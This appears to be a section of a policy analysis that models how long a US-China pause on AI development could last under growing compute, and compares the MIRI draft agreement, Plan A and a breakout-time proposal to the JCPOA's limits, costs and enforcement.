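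### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. Gan considers a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their models, each worried that the other will continue in secret. Breakout for the follower means catching up with the paused leader, a narrower definition than reaching a dangerous capability.

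The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through what Gan calls diffusion:

Follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, the follower at first learns a lot from it, but has less left to learn as the gap closes. If own research runs at a constant speed, the time to catch up is:

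Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. For example, if diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month and initially contributes 3.9 times as much as own research, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind.

In the full model, computing power doubles every six months. Doubling a country's research speed takes four times the computing power, so research speed doubles once a year. Gan sets the follower six months behind and assumes it would catch up in 12 months, which implies that it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion.

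During the pause, both countries obey the agreement and the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. The later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. If Iran had held its uranium stock constant under the JCPOA but kept adding centrifuges, its breakout time would have fallen for the same reason.

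The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors must find the violation within this window for the leader to respond before the follower overtakes it. This requirement applies Albert Wohlstetter's condition for useful warning to AI.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. On an arbitrary scale, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and a secret advance that the other country never answers at 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as a mutual pause.

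A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Under Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the required monitoring exceeds that limit when the window is shorter than a critical 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
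|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.699 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the pause's value to either country. That date changes greatly when Gan changes the assumptions.

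| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| Leader would get 60 percent of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
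| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, well below the critical window of 6.9 months. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if China builds the chip industry it wants. Cheaper monitoring could make such an agreement viable, since halving the cost of monitoring also halves the critical window to 3.45 months.

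These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of pausing and racing without evidence and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. That scenario also puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development continues at full speed. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead of milder ones, restarting looks so dangerous at first that the leader would not restart even if the other country cheated. Both countries would then cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

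The standard of deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of detection would succeed about two times in three. That matters a great deal if one successful breakout could be catastrophic. Under Gan's formula, catching 90 percent of attempts within the burden the countries are willing to accept would require a window of about 41 months, far longer than the 12 months available at the start.

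Overtaking a paused rival may not be decisive either. In Gan's example, a leader that never noticed the cheating would restart on schedule after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model is fairly convincing evidence that growing computing power shortens the warning time during a pause, but it does not establish how many months any real agreement would last.

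### Limits modelled on the Iran deal

The JCPOA's negotiators chose a breakout time and then set limits on centrifuges, uranium stocks and enrichment to achieve it. Three AI proposals would also limit capability, but they differ in how much of it they would leave in place.

| | JCPOA | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A | Breakout-time proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far a state may go | 3.67 percent enrichment | 10^24 FLOP for a new model | About the level of top human experts | Two to three years short of danger |
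| Capacity | 5,060 centrifuges enriching | Chips in monitored sites, with possible limits on production | Chips declared and counted | A limit on chips held by any one owner |
| Existing stock | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Existing models stay, with limits on further training | Models stay at the paused level | Developers delete the most capable models |
| Research | Small-scale centrifuge testing | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence | Open to other countries | Ban on making AI more efficient |
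| Duration | 10 to 15 years for the main limits | Until development is safe, possibly decades | 2035 to 2040 | Not fixed |

**The MIRI draft agreement** is the most detailed proposal. Its ban would start at 10^24 FLOP for training new models and at 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing ones. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. The 10^24 limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, to allow for improvements in training methods.

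Countries would have 120 days to move any group of more than 16 H100-class chips into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. With a faster number format than the earlier illustration assumed, sixteen chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with the stated aim of preventing a rapid breakout. In Gan's model, this limit would address the cause of the shrinking window.

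The draft would still leave a country that has 100,000 chips about seven hours from the training limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing chips to exist might make breakout too quick, and that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips for their benefits and rely on monitoring and a determined response. Gathering chips in known places would help the response by making them easier for other countries to disable. The JCPOA's ban on enrichment inside the mountain at Fordow had a similar purpose.

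This compromise looked safer in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, an agreement signed in 2026 would probably need those controls from the start. Under the draft, inspectors can compare a chip's activity with the patterns of training, but it is much harder to tell whether people are using a permitted model to serve customers or to develop its successor.

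**Plan A**, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a later pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny.

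Pausing that late preserves more of AI's benefits, but both countries would then have systems able to do expert research on the next step. Open research would make secret work easier to notice, but it would also give every country the same methods. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. It would therefore work only if monitoring were cheaper, computing power grew more slowly, or the two countries valued the pause more than Gan assumes.

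**The breakout-time proposal**, published online in September 2026, copies the JCPOA most directly. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. Limits on models and chips would keep every developer at least two to three years from building such AI. The target is that long because estimates are uncertain, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority running the agreement would lower the limits.

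The proposal justifies its large margin partly on the grounds that each kilogram of enriched uranium takes the same work, whereas each advance in AI makes the next one faster. The claim about uranium is true of output at a fixed enrichment level, since a second 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes as much work as the first. But it is wrong about the path to weapons grade, where most of the work comes before the uranium reaches even 5 percent. A state moving up the enrichment scale therefore gets closer to a bomb at an accelerating rate, which is why the JCPOA's low enrichment limit mattered so much.

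Unlike enriched uranium, which does not improve the centrifuges, a better model can improve AI research. Engineers can also calculate the remaining enrichment work from a formula, but no such formula exists for the remaining AI research. Both differences support the proposal's wide margin, and the history of enrichment supports its preference for stopping early.

Reaching a breakout time of two to three years would be difficult. The proposal estimated that AI able to improve itself was one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best freely downloadable models were six to eight months behind the leading ones. If developers deleted every model better than the downloadable ones, breakout time would be 18 to 32 months. Any further delay would have to come from cutting chips and research. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran gave up, but would struggle to prove that a developer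 had kept no copy of a deleted model.

Countries could also slow the follower's learning. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time. Countries could reduce diffusion by, for example, protecting research and model weights from theft. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, adds 1.3 months. Neither calculation includes the cost of these measures.

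### Cost, research freedom and enforcement

Stricter limits would have greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, harm the industry and financial markets, end the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that exceptions could cover medicine and self-driving cars, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the losses. This reply is strong if the risk is anywhere near that high, but governments that think the risk is tiny will not accept it. The estimate also rests on expert opinion, which varies widely.

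A time limit might make restrictions easier to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. It also recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as Article X of the NPT does. A withdrawing country would keep its chips, so other countries would have only the remaining breakout time to respond.

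The research limits are the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft. They would restrict work on better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to train a model across scattered computers. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute would soon fail without it. If progress continues at its historical rate, work that would take 1,000 chips eight years today would take them less than four months three years from now.

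They cite the secrecy the United States has imposed on nuclear weapons research since 1946 and the voluntary limits biologists adopted on some genetic experiments in 1975. Neither precedent closely matches AI research. Nuclear secrecy began inside a government programme, while many AI methods are already public, and the biologists largely agreed with their restrictions. Officials would also find it hard to separate permitted work, such as medical AI, from research that improves all models, and they would have a great deal of power over where to draw the line.

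Critics worry that such powers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built by a private company could put even more power in the hands of one to ten people. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but courts and legislatures would still need to supervise the inspectors.

Enforcement is easiest for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-class chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could break the 10^24 limit in a month. The limit leaves some margin for such cheating, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 larger models by mid-2025 without catastrophe. That margin would shrink as methods improved.

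Tracking researchers may also become less useful. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable, but AI is taking over a growing share of their work.

The draft's enforcement is weakest politically, because inspectors would need the consent of every member of an executive council to search a suspected site at short notice. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Each would still receive all the inspectors' data and could use its own intelligence agencies. A refusal would itself be a warning, as it was when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.
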